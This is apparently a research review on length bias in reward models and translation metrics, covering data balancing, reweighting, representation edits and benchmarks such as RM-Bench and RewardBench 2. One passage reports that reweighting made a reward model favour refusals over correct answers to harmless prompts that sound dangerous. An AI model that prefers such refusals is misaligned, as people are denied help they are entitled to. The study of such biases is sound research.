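In an early study of this kind, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries. As one check, they had people edit summaries to improve them, which made some shorter and others longer. They then measured how often each reward model and other people preferred the edited version.

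| | Prefers the edit when it shortens | Prefers the edit when it lengthens | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B reward model | 63.6% | 86.8% | 23.2 |
| 6.7B reward model | 66.0% | 89.2% | 23.2 |
| People | 76.2% | 88.6% | 12.4 |

The larger model preferred both the lengthening and the shortening edits 2.4 points more often than the smaller one did, so the gap between the two kinds of edit didn't change. People also preferred the lengthening edits more often, by 12.4 points, either because the shortening edits were less clearly improvements or because people lean toward longer summaries too. Subtracting that from the models' gap leaves 10.8 points at both sizes.

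The larger reward model improved relative to people on both kinds of edit. On shortening edits, it fell 10.2 points short of people, compared with 12.6 for the smaller model. On lengthening edits, it scored 0.6 points above people, while the smaller model scored 1.8 below. The simplest reading is that the larger model got better at recognizing improvements in general and kept the same lean toward length. On a log-odds scale, which allows for percentages having less room to rise near 100, the gap between lengthening and shortening edits widened a little, from 1.33 to 1.45, compared with 0.89 for people.

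These differences are small enough to need caution. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the study's main text reports 62.6% on shortening edits, compared with 76.4% for people, which doesn't match the more detailed results. If 62.6% is right, the larger model did slightly worse on these edits than the smaller one. Other tests in the study padded summaries, and their results moved in opposite directions as model size increased. The edits were also designed to change quality along with length, so the human baseline has to serve as the control that a test changing only length would provide.

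Even so, the result fits poorly with the capacity argument. The model grew fivefold and recognized more of the improvements, as expected under that argument, but its excess preference for longer text stayed the same.

### Slightly skewed labels, strongly correlated scores

Singhal and colleagues posted their study of length in October 2023 and revised it in July 2024. Nearly all of its reward models have 7 billion parameters, so it provides little direct evidence about the effect of size. It does show that a reward model can have a strong length correlation even when the skew in its labels is small.

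Applying the formula above to the skew in each dataset's labels gives a saving from length alone of 0.007 per pair on WebGPT, 0.019 on Stack and 0.035 on RLCD. WebGPT had the smallest saving but produced the strongest correlation between score and length, so the saving did not determine how heavily a reward model relied on length.

So the skew in the labels can't be the whole explanation. WebGPT was also the smallest dataset, with about 18,000 training pairs versus 40,000 for RLCD and 100,000 for Stack, and its reward model was the least accurate. A model that learns little else from its data will rely on length even when length is a poor guide, which is the capacity argument. The persistence argument requires evidence that changing the labels changes the length preference while model size stays the same.

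Singhal and colleagues ran that experiment by balancing the data. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in bins of 10 tokens. For each size of difference, they dropped pairs until the longer response was chosen as often as the shorter one, so that length alone no longer predicted which response had won.

They tried two other changes to the training data. Random pairing adds examples in which a response that raters had rejected for a prompt counts as chosen over a response to a different prompt, which teaches the model to reward relevance. Confidence truncation keeps only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had little confidence, about half of the data.

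| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |

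On WebGPT and Stack, balancing changed the correlation from strongly positive to slightly negative, with no change in the model's parameter count. This is good evidence that the skew caused the length preference on those two datasets, and that a model of this size need not have the preference once the skew is removed.

Balancing lowered accuracy. The balanced WebGPT model, at 52.6%, was right less often than a rule that always picks the longer response. Some loss is unsurprising, since length helps predict the labels. Balancing also discards data, at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT and 26% in RLCD, if the training pairs are as skewed as the datasets overall. On Stack, the balanced model still reached 61.9%, and Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models can learn features independent of length.

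RLCD is the exception. Its correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the balanced labels no longer favoured longer responses. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the bias may be harder to eliminate there. But the correlation may not be bias, because RLCD's rejected responses are deliberately unhelpful, so a reward model trained on them may learn to detect helpful detail, and longer responses usually contain more of it. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but in either case, something other than the overall skew in the labels kept scores rising with length.

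### A reward model that favoured shorter responses

Reward models' preference for length seems to depend on what raters were asked to judge, not just on how the models are built. Singhal and colleagues trained another model on harmlessness preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic. It was right on 68% of held-out pairs and tended to score shorter responses to the same prompt higher, with a correlation between score and length of about −0.3.

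They consider this unsurprising, because a short response, such as a refusal, is often the harmless one. The sign of the correlation depended on the task. They also found that a policy trained against this reward model didn't become wordier.

The result is consistent with the model learning the direction of its length preference from the labels. It doesn't prove this, because Singhal and colleagues don't report how often the chosen response was the shorter one in the harmlessness data. A reward model that detected refusals accurately would also score short responses higher, even if it had no preference for brevity.

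If the account is right, a larger model that matched its labels more closely could develop a stronger preference for short answers on one dataset and for long answers on another.

### Confident predictions followed length

Balancing shows that the labels matter, but it doesn't explain why a skew as slight as WebGPT's had such a strong effect. To find out, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data. After each pass except the first, they recorded the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one for each training pair. The average of these differences is the model's confidence on that pair. A large positive value means that the model scored the chosen response well above the rejected one, and a large negative value means the reverse.

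Most pairs stayed near zero. The models had learned almost nothing about which response raters preferred in them, even after several passes.

They then grouped the pairs by the model's confidence and checked how often the chosen response was the longer one in each group. The share rose steadily with confidence. The chosen response was usually the longer one when the model was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong, so in both cases the model had usually scored the longer response higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

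This explains how a rule that is right 55.7% of the time can dominate a model's scores. If the model can't distinguish the two responses in most pairs, it gives them similar scores, and the few large differences come from the pairs where length makes the choice easy. Those large differences have the most influence on a correlation coefficient.

Discarding the easy pairs didn't remove the length bias. In the table above, the WebGPT model trained only on low-confidence pairs still had a correlation of 0.67 and lost 2.7 points of accuracy. When Singhal and colleagues removed the easy examples from RLCD, the new model's confidence clustered more tightly around zero, much as it had on WebGPT.

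A 7-billion-parameter model might fail to learn the pairs whose confidence stayed near zero for two reasons. The difference between the responses may be too subtle for it, in which case a larger model should do better. Or the label may be close to random, because the responses are about equally good or because raters disagree, in which case a larger model could only memorize the label. The argument that the length preference persists relies on the second explanation, but the confidence measurements can't distinguish between the two, because both leave a pair near zero.

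### What the 13-billion-parameter check can show

Singhal and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter model, which was right on 81.2% of pairs in the setting where their 7-billion-parameter model was right on 80%. The larger model also started from LLaMA-2, a newer pretrained model than the original LLaMA, so the two upgrades together raised accuracy by about a percentage point. If subtle differences between responses had been the main obstacle, one might have expected a larger gain. The small gain is some evidence that the labels were limiting accuracy, at least between these two sizes.

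The 13-billion-parameter model is much weaker evidence about length, because Singhal and colleagues did not report how strongly its scores correlated with length. They inferred that the results would be qualitatively similar because accuracy had hardly changed. Their own experiments with training data show why that inference is risky. Random pairing left RLCD accuracy at 80% but cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43. On WebGPT, it raised accuracy by one point and halved the correlation. A reward model can therefore become much less dependent on length with almost no change in accuracy, and the 13-billion-parameter model might have done so.

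They did not measure the correlation, and a lower one would also have been hard to interpret because the pretrained model changed. To compare models trained with the same recipe, they would have needed the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2.

### A translation metric at three sizes

Machine translation offers a cleaner comparison of sizes, though with a different kind of model. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied MetricX-24, a Google model that scores translations. The study used the quality-estimation version, which scores a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. Developers use these scores much as they use reward model scores, to filter training data and choose among candidate translations.

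MetricX-24 was trained on ratings by people who mark each error in a translation. Each minor error adds one penalty point and each major error adds five. Google has released the metric in three sizes, Large, XL and XXL, all trained on the same data. Each is built on the version of mT5, a multilingual language model, that has the same name. Those versions have roughly 1.2 billion, 3.7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

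Zhang and colleagues asked whether the metric's length bias came from underfitting, meaning the smaller versions lack the capacity to separate length from quality. If so, the bias should shrink from Large to XXL.

Their test comes close to comparing texts that differ only in length. They took passages of 200 to 500 tokens in ten language pairs, covering translation both from and into English, and had a language model write five rephrased translations of each. They picked the two that scored best against a professional translation, and discarded the passage if those two scores were nearly identical or too far apart. Two professional bilingual annotators then judged each remaining pair without being told which version was meant to be shorter, and a pair was kept only if both called the versions equal in quality. This left 844 pairs translated from English and 915 translated into English.

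An unbiased metric should prefer the shorter version half the time. The averages over ten languages were:

| Version | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| XL | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| XXL | 54.7% | 51.1% |

The preference for shorter translations rose a little with each increase in model size, and the largest version was the furthest from 50%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't reliably reduce the bias, and they blame the training data that all three versions share.

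The first half of that conclusion holds up, but "persistent bias" overstates the results. With about 844 pairs, each average from English has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 51.6% for Large is within one standard error of no preference, so the smallest model had little measurable average bias for size to remove. The 54.7% for XXL is well outside that range, but the 3.1-point rise from Large to XXL could still be chance. None of the three averages into English differs clearly from 50%.

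Zhang and colleagues also point to individual languages. From English into German, the preference for the shorter version went from 58.2% in Large to 44.0% in XL and 49.5% in XXL. They interpret such shifts as larger models changing which languages the bias affects, and in which direction. But each percentage is based on only 66 to 108 pairs, so even random choices would differ from 50% by about 4 points on average. The actual differences for translation from English averaged 7.3 points in Large, 5.3 in XL and 5.7 in XXL. For translation into English, they averaged 3.3, 4.4 and 3.7. Most of the variation between languages is therefore what chance would produce, and for translation from English it was largest in the smallest model.

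### Two length effects in the same metric

The main evidence that training data is the cause comes from another experiment. Zhang and colleagues took the first five segments of a document and joined them one at a time into a longer passage. Each segment was a sentence or two with an error-free translation, so the score should have stayed level. Instead, MetricX-24's score fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points out of 100, depending on the language.

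They traced this fall to the ratings. In translation data rated by people, longer texts are less likely to be free of errors because they offer more chances to make a mistake. MetricX-24's scores showed the same pattern. When they retrained the metric to predict errors relative to length instead of total errors, the fall shrank for passages of more than three segments.

But Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment at the three sizes. They compared sizes using the paraphrase pairs, and they say that the first experiment measures the effect of more content and the second the effect of wordier phrasing. Their results support this distinction. All six metrics in the first experiment gave lower scores to longer passages. In the second, some favoured the shorter paraphrase, while Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, favoured the longer one in about 59%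 of cases from English. The fall in score also has a well-supported cause in the data, whereas the evidence about what causes the preference between paraphrases is less direct.

### From translation to chat

MetricX-24 differs most obviously from a chat reward model in the direction of its bias, since it penalizes length. It can still illustrate the same mechanism because, under the persistence argument, a model reproduces whatever link between length and quality its labels contain. That link is negative in ratings that add up errors and positive in most preference data on helpfulness.

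Other differences make the evidence indirect. MetricX-24 learns to predict a rating for a single text, without comparing two responses or using a Bradley-Terry loss. Total error ratings also legitimately rise with length, so a model that has learned the rating scheme correctly will associate length with higher error ratings to some extent.

The texts also differ. A translator has to convey what the source says, so a longer version of the same passage is mostly wordier. A chatbot can lengthen an answer with further facts, examples or warnings, some of which the reader may want. A chat reward model therefore has to judge whether the added material is worth including. Extra capacity might help most with that judgment, which the paraphrase test hardly requires.

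The range of lengths was narrow too. In about 60% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, the longer translation was at most 20 tokens longer, in passages of a few hundred tokens. Reward models of every size could be unaffected by a 20-token difference and still give a large bonus to a response nearly three times as long, like the expanded mathematics solutions that Fein and colleagues used.

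## The case that training data matters more than size

Some researchers attribute length bias mainly to the preference pairs used in training. They argue that how the pairs are chosen and labelled determines whether a reward model favours long or short responses and how strongly, while the number of parameters matters much less. This is a stronger claim than saying that a length preference persists as models grow, because it also predicts that models of different sizes trained on the same pairs will have about the same preference, and that developers can weaken or reverse it at any size by changing the pairs.

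### Padded solutions and five reward models

The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues allows a rough check of both predictions. In it, the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems, then padded the correct ones to nearly three times their length. Each percentage below is the share of problems on which a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. A negative gap means padding counts against a correct solution.

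| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |

The two Skywork-Qwen models come from the same training pipeline, but one has thirteen times as many parameters as the other. The larger model was right more often on both versions, but its penalty for padding was no smaller, at 0.83 on a log-odds scale compared with 0.61 for the smaller model.

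Fein and colleagues show the 95% confidence intervals only in a chart and don't test the two sizes against each other. A rough estimate of the uncertainty depends on how many test problems they used. With the 1,319 in GSM8K's own test split, the 2.1-point difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 2.3 points if the four accuracies were independent, so it could easily be chance. With the 7,468 in their multiple-choice version of the dataset, the standard error would be about 1.0, so the larger model probably would have the wider gap. Even with 1,319 problems, the 95% interval would exclude a reduction in the gap of more than 2.5 points. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same pipeline could behave differently from both.

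Two models of equal size differed more than two models of different sizes from the same pipeline. Skywork-Llama and the Allen Institute model both start from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but their developers used different training data, and their gaps are 17.5 points apart. Skywork-Llama and the larger Skywork-Qwen model share a pipeline but start from different pretrained models, and their gaps are 6.4 points apart. The contrast is greatest among the small models. DeBERTa, with roughly 0.4 billion parameters, strongly favours the padded solutions that the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion, penalizes.

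Training data seems to matter most, then the pretrained model, then the number of parameters. That ranking rests on very few comparisons, and the ones that favour data have other possible explanations. The Allen Institute and Skywork teams may have used different training settings as well as different training pairs. DeBERTa is an older kind of network that performs at chance on the concise solutions, so it may have had little except length to base its scores on.

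The test could also make a better reward model look more biased. The 8-billion-parameter model that generated the padding may have added faulty steps while keeping the final answer correct, and Fein and colleagues don't report checking the added reasoning. A reward model should lower the score for such mistakes, and the larger Skywork-Qwen model would presumably detect more of them.

### Penalizing padding while correlating with length

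Score correlates positively with length on RewardBench 2 for all five models, including the four that penalize padding. The table also shows two correlations that Fein and colleagues measured within prompts, using 64 sampled responses per prompt. The RewardBench 2 figures are Spearman correlations pooled over all prompts, and the within-prompt figures are Pearson correlations.

| Reward model | Padding gap | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompt | GSM8K, within prompt |
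|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | −11.8 | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | −13.9 | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | −7.5 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Allen Institute, 8B | −25.0 | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |

A reward model can penalize padding and still give longer responses higher scores, because most long responses also contain more useful content. Suppose each word of useful content adds 0.01 to the score and each word of padding subtracts 0.01. If the amounts of useful content and padding vary independently between responses, with standard deviations of 150 and 50 words, the correlation between score and total length is 0.80, even though adding only padding to a response always lowers its score.

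Pooling across prompts can raise the correlation further, but the Allen Institute model's results show that pooling isn't the whole explanation. On GSM8K, its correlation within each problem was only 0.030, yet the model lost 25 points when the correct solution to the same kind of problem became nearly three times as long. Solutions sampled from one model probably vary much less in length than that, and their lengths may also be related to whether they are correct.

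The RewardBench 2 column is the study's best evidence against the view that data matters more than size. The correlation fell from 0.465 in the smaller Skywork-Qwen model to 0.296 in the larger one, and the 95% intervals (0.447 to 0.482 and 0.275 to 0.316) are far apart. Part of the fall could come from better detection of quality, since the larger model was right on 85.4% of RewardBench 2 and the smaller one on 69.8%. But a real reduction in the weight given to length would also lower the correlation. The larger model's correlation is also closer to zero in both within-prompt columns, though only by about 0.02 in each.

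### Removing the length direction

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the length bias from finished reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model produces its score, it holds a long list of numbers, h, that represents the prompt and response. They averaged h over the verbose correct solutions and over the concise ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p along which verbose and concise solutions differ. They then deleted the part of h that lies along p:

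h_new = h − (p · h) p.

If the last layer is linear, with weights w, the new score is

r_new = r − (p · h)(w · p).

Each response's score therefore drops in proportion to how far the response lies along the length direction. Verbose and concise solutions then have equal average scores on the solutions used to find p, because the whole difference between their averages lies along p. Their average scores may still differ on new problems.

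On the test problems, the gaps shrank to −3.0 and −3.1 points in the smaller and larger Skywork-Qwen models, −6.4 in the Allen Institute model and +0.8 in DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama's gap shrank only from −7.5 to −5.5, and its accuracy on verbose solutions didn't improve significantly. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point in the four newer models.

These results count against the version of the capacity argument that says a reward model gives low scores to long solutions because it can't judge them. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% without new parameters or further training. It must already have had the information to prefer most of these solutions, but a learned penalty on length outweighed it. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its apparent success there came from length.

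Size did affect how the models represent length. In another test, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using h, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the second classifier scored 0.770 on the smaller Skywork-Qwen model and 0.655 on the larger. The smaller model seems to spread information about length over more directions. This makes the information harder to remove, but it doesn't show that the smaller model relies on it more.

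The deletion also had the expected effect on RewardBench 2. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The Allen Institute model's correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, because deleting a penalty on length lets longer responses score higher. Fein and colleagues report no significant change for Skywork-Llama, which went from 0.267 to 0.305, but that conclusion needs checking because 0.305 falls outside the interval they print for it, 0.256 to 0.298. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

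### Which responses the corrected models selected

Best-of-N selection gives a more practical test. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues found a new length direction by comparing the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. They then used each reward model to choose among 64 responses to each of 512 other prompts. The correction reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.035.

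In comparisons between selections made with and without the correction, using a win rate that adjusts for length, the corrected DeBERTa model won 54.4% and the three corrected Skywork models won between 51.5% and 51.8%. The corrected Allen Institute model won 46.2%, significantly below half, even though its correlation with length had moved closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011. A reward model can therefore select worse responses even when it becomes less dependent on length.

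On 807 GSM8K problems, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the other four changed by more than 0.2 points. Those four already had within-prompt correlations with length close to zero on these problems. A penalty that takes up to 25 points from a reward model on deliberately padded solutions may therefore have little effect when the candidates are ordinary samples.

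### How Skywork's developers curated the pairs

Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty in the newer models to overcorrection by developers, who had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose responses. The best-documented case is the training data for the three Skywork models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained on 26 million of them.

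The first stage of curation ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. People checked one set under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and run the code for programming answers. Language models labelled a second set, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and used its errors to decide what to label next. For each human-checked pair that the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. For each pair it got right, they retrieved up to 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right response. The limit was therefore four pairs at 60% and one at 90%.

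None of these steps selects pairs by length, but the loop could still change the reward model's length preference. A reward model that relies on length makes most of its errors on pairs whose shorter response is better. Retrieving more pairs like its errors could therefore add more pairs of this kind, and with enough of them the model would start to favour short responses. The effect may be weak, because the retrieval compares prompts and descriptions of what a good answer needs, not the responses themselves.

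The second stage used no human labels. Pairs on which the first-stage reward model was already confident went into the larger training set without relabelling, so any length preference that model had could influence which labels went unchecked.

The padding test shows that the Skywork models penalize verbose solutions. It doesn't show that curation caused the penalty, because Fein and colleagues didn't test a model of the same size trained on the uncurated pairs. Studies that change the data and retrain the same model provide stronger evidence about cause.

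### Adding pairs that separate length from quality

Singhal and colleagues balanced length by removing pairs from the training data, but developers can also add pairs. Fein and colleagues list RRM, a 2024 method for training more robust reward models, among the techniques that do so. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes two later approaches. Srivastava and colleagues (2025) generate counterfactual pairs, synthetic examples that vary a response in controlled ways, and aim to do so without naming the misleading feature in advance. Moya and colleagues (2026) add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter. They prove, for a simplified model of preference training, that ties reduce reliance on such features without weakening what the model learns about real quality.

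Ties help because the Bradley-Terry loss on a tie is lowest when both responses get the same score, so any bonus for length raises it. In the earlier example, where raters chose the longer response in 60% of pairs, the best bonus for a reward model that detects only length was 0.41. Suppose developers add an equal number of ties between long and short responses. Each tie counts as half a win for each side, so the longer response's share of wins falls to 55% and the best bonus falls to 0.20.

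Ties alone can't make this bonus negative, but pairs in which the shorter response always wins can. If such pairs made up 30% of the training set and the original pairs made up the other 70%, the longer response would win 42% of the time and the best bonus would be ln(0.42/0.58) = −0.32. A developer who adds too many examples of concise answers beating wordy ones will replace a bias toward long responses with a bias toward short ones. The figures would differ in a model that also detects quality, because quality would explain some of the added labels.

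### Reweighting the pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet kept the same preference pairs but changed how much each one counted in training. They trained a reward model from Google's open 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork team's earlier dataset. Liu and colleagues later used that dataset as the starting point for their own curation.

RM-Bench measures style bias using 1,327 prompts, with correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. On Easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, on Normal pairs the styles match, and on Hard pairs the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. The Gemma model scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard.

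To find out which training pairs were responsible, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fitted the data. In each copy they recorded the loss on every training pair and on each of the three RM-Bench splits. The susceptibility of a split to a training pair is

χ = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss),

calculated across the copies. If the copies that do better on a pair also tend to do better on the Hard split, χ is negative, and giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

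They then set a target, which was to raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Normal and Hard ones, and solved for the smallest changes in weight that should achieve it to a first approximation. The new training loss is the weighted average

loss = Σ ρⱼ · lossⱼ / Σ ρⱼ,

where ρⱼ is the weight of pair j. For the 5.3% of pairs that received a negative weight, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels and dropped the minus sign.

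Retraining on the reweighted pairs raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 14.2 points, averaged over five runs, and lowered it on Easy pairs by 14.0. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On chat questions, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, which left the two almost equal. On programming questions, no accuracy changed by as much as a point.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so the gain on Hard pairs is less impressive than a gain on an unseen test would be. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points, and they had looked at that benchmark too when choosing their settings. Still, the same pretrained model trained on the same texts ended up with a much weaker preference for elaborate responses.

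### Too strong a correction against length

The reweighting did harm in one area, RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is an answer instead of a refusal. On the Easy pairs of this kind, where the answer is usually much longer than the refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet found 2,112 training pairs with the same pattern, in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% had their labels reversed. Most came from WildGuard, a safety dataset with many harmless prompts in alarming language. When the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained, the 44-point loss shrank to 13 points, while Hard accuracy over the whole benchmark still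 rose by 14.6 points. These pairs, under 3% of the training set, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of that loss.

This is the clearest evidence here that training data can cause overcorrection. It also shows why discouraging length in general is risky, since longer responses are sometimes better.

The earlier weights had a correlation of −0.228 with how many more words the chosen response had than the rejected one, so length explains only about 5% of their variation. To isolate the effect of length, Wang, Donoway and Murfet built cruder weights that depended only on length, and these had a larger effect. After one training run, accuracy was 46.3% on Easy pairs and 72.0% on Hard ones. The model now favoured the plainer response, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 had dropped from 74.0% to 64.6%.

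This comparison doesn't prove that a simple length correction must fail, because the one tested was extremely strong. The formula gives each pair a weight of about 0.97 − 2.47z, where z is the chosen response's length advantage in standard deviations from the average, and applies to pairs with z between −1 and 1. The weight turns negative once z passes 0.39, so training reversed the raters' choice on every pair in that range whose chosen response had even a moderately larger length advantage than average. The researchers acknowledge that a milder setting might have struck a better balance. The result is still strong evidence about cause, because new weights on the same pairs reversed the style preference of a 9-billion-parameter model.

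### The same weights at three sizes

Wang, Donoway and Murfet also trained Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters on the same pairs, with and without the weights they had calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model. This allows a direct comparison of the effects of data and size.

| Gemma 2 reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, original data | 85.8% | 67.2% | 41.5% | 44.3 |
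| 9B, original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| 27B, original data | 87.7% | 71.2% | 44.3% | 43.4 |
| 2B, reweighted | 68.1% | 65.9% | 57.6% | 10.5 |
| 9B, reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 17.0 |
| 27B, reweighted | 71.7% | 69.9% | 57.9% | 13.8 |

On the original data, Hard accuracy rose by 2.8 points from the smallest model to the largest. With five runs at each size, the standard error of that rise is about 0.6, so it is probably real. But Normal accuracy, where style can't help or hurt, rose by 4.0 points, so the larger model seems to judge content better without relying less on style. The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy stayed at about 44 points across sizes. Reweighting cut it by 28 to 34 points at every size, while Normal accuracy fell slightly.

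In these models, size affected how well the reward model judged content, and data affected how much it favoured elaborate responses. This supports the view that data matters more than size for length bias. It is also consistent with the results on edited summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' early study, where a larger model recognized more improvements than a smaller one but favoured longer summaries just as much.

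The models weren't trained in exactly the same way. The learning rate was four times as high for the 2-billion-parameter model as for the 9-billion one, and the largest model used batches twice as big. RM-Bench also varies formatting together with length, so the 44 points don't measure length bias alone.

The weights helped much less on a different pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, where they raised Hard accuracy by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Llama may respond differently to the same pairs, or the cause may be its learning rate, which was five times that of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Either way, the data alone don't determine the bias.

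However, new training data can raise accuracy considerably with the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Skywork's earlier reward model got 49.3% of RM-Bench's Hard pairs right, and the version trained on the 26 million curated pairs got 86.5%. The newer version had both better labels and several hundred times as many pairs, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Within the newer series, accuracy on Hard pairs also rises with model size.

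## What reward model benchmarks show across sizes

A larger reward model may get more of RM-Bench's Hard pairs right because it rewards elaborate style less, or because it detects more errors. Benchmark scores don't easily separate these explanations, and most benchmarks don't test length. But the benchmarks cover well over a hundred reward models, including a few families whose members differ mainly in size.

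### What the benchmarks test

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, divided into four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). None of the groups varies length on purpose, but Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that always picking the shorter response gets 60% of the whole benchmark and 90% of the hard chat group right. A reward model biased towards short responses would therefore do well on hard chat. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, RewardBench scores had come to correlate negatively with performance after RLHF.

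*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The six areas are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties, and none of them is designed to compare long responses with short ones.

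The ties questions, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers and test for arbitrary preferences among them. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers. Larger models do much better. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3, the ties score rose from 34.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 72.9% at 8 billion. Two models that Malik and colleagues trained on the same data scored 76.4% at 8 billion and 88.3% at 70 billion. Arbitrary preferences seem to matter less, relative to correctness, as reward models grow. But answers such as "red" and "green" hardly differ in length, so the result may not extend to length bias.

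### RM-Bench's nine comparisons

RM-Bench varies length deliberately. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, used GPT-4o to write most of the correct and incorrect responses. For chat prompts, they had it insert factual errors into a correct answer, and human annotators checked the results. GPT-4o then made the other two styles by stripping the Markdown formatting from each response and summarizing the result. Pairing the three correct responses with the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons:

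| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each of the Easy, Normal and Hard scores is the average accuracy over three cells. One example shows why the Hard cells are difficult. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence description of Schrödinger's cat. Changing one word to make the description false lowered the score only to 4.47, and adding a clause to the false version raised it to 4.66.

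The style gap is Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy. A gap near zero doesn't always mean that a reward model ignores style, because random guessing would also produce a gap near zero.

The style gap mixes length with formatting, in proportions that depend on the subject. Correct chat responses average 40 tokens in the concise version, 351 in the detailed one and 423 with Markdown. For programming, the averages are 503, 628 and 664, so length differs much less between versions. The plain and Markdown versions also differ in length, most of all in the safety questions, where the Markdown version averages 385 tokens and the plain one 172. Lengths aren't perfectly matched in the Normal cells either. In chat, the incorrect detailed responses average 406 tokens, 55 more than the correct ones, which puts a reward model that favours length at a slight disadvantage.

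### The first scores, from 2024

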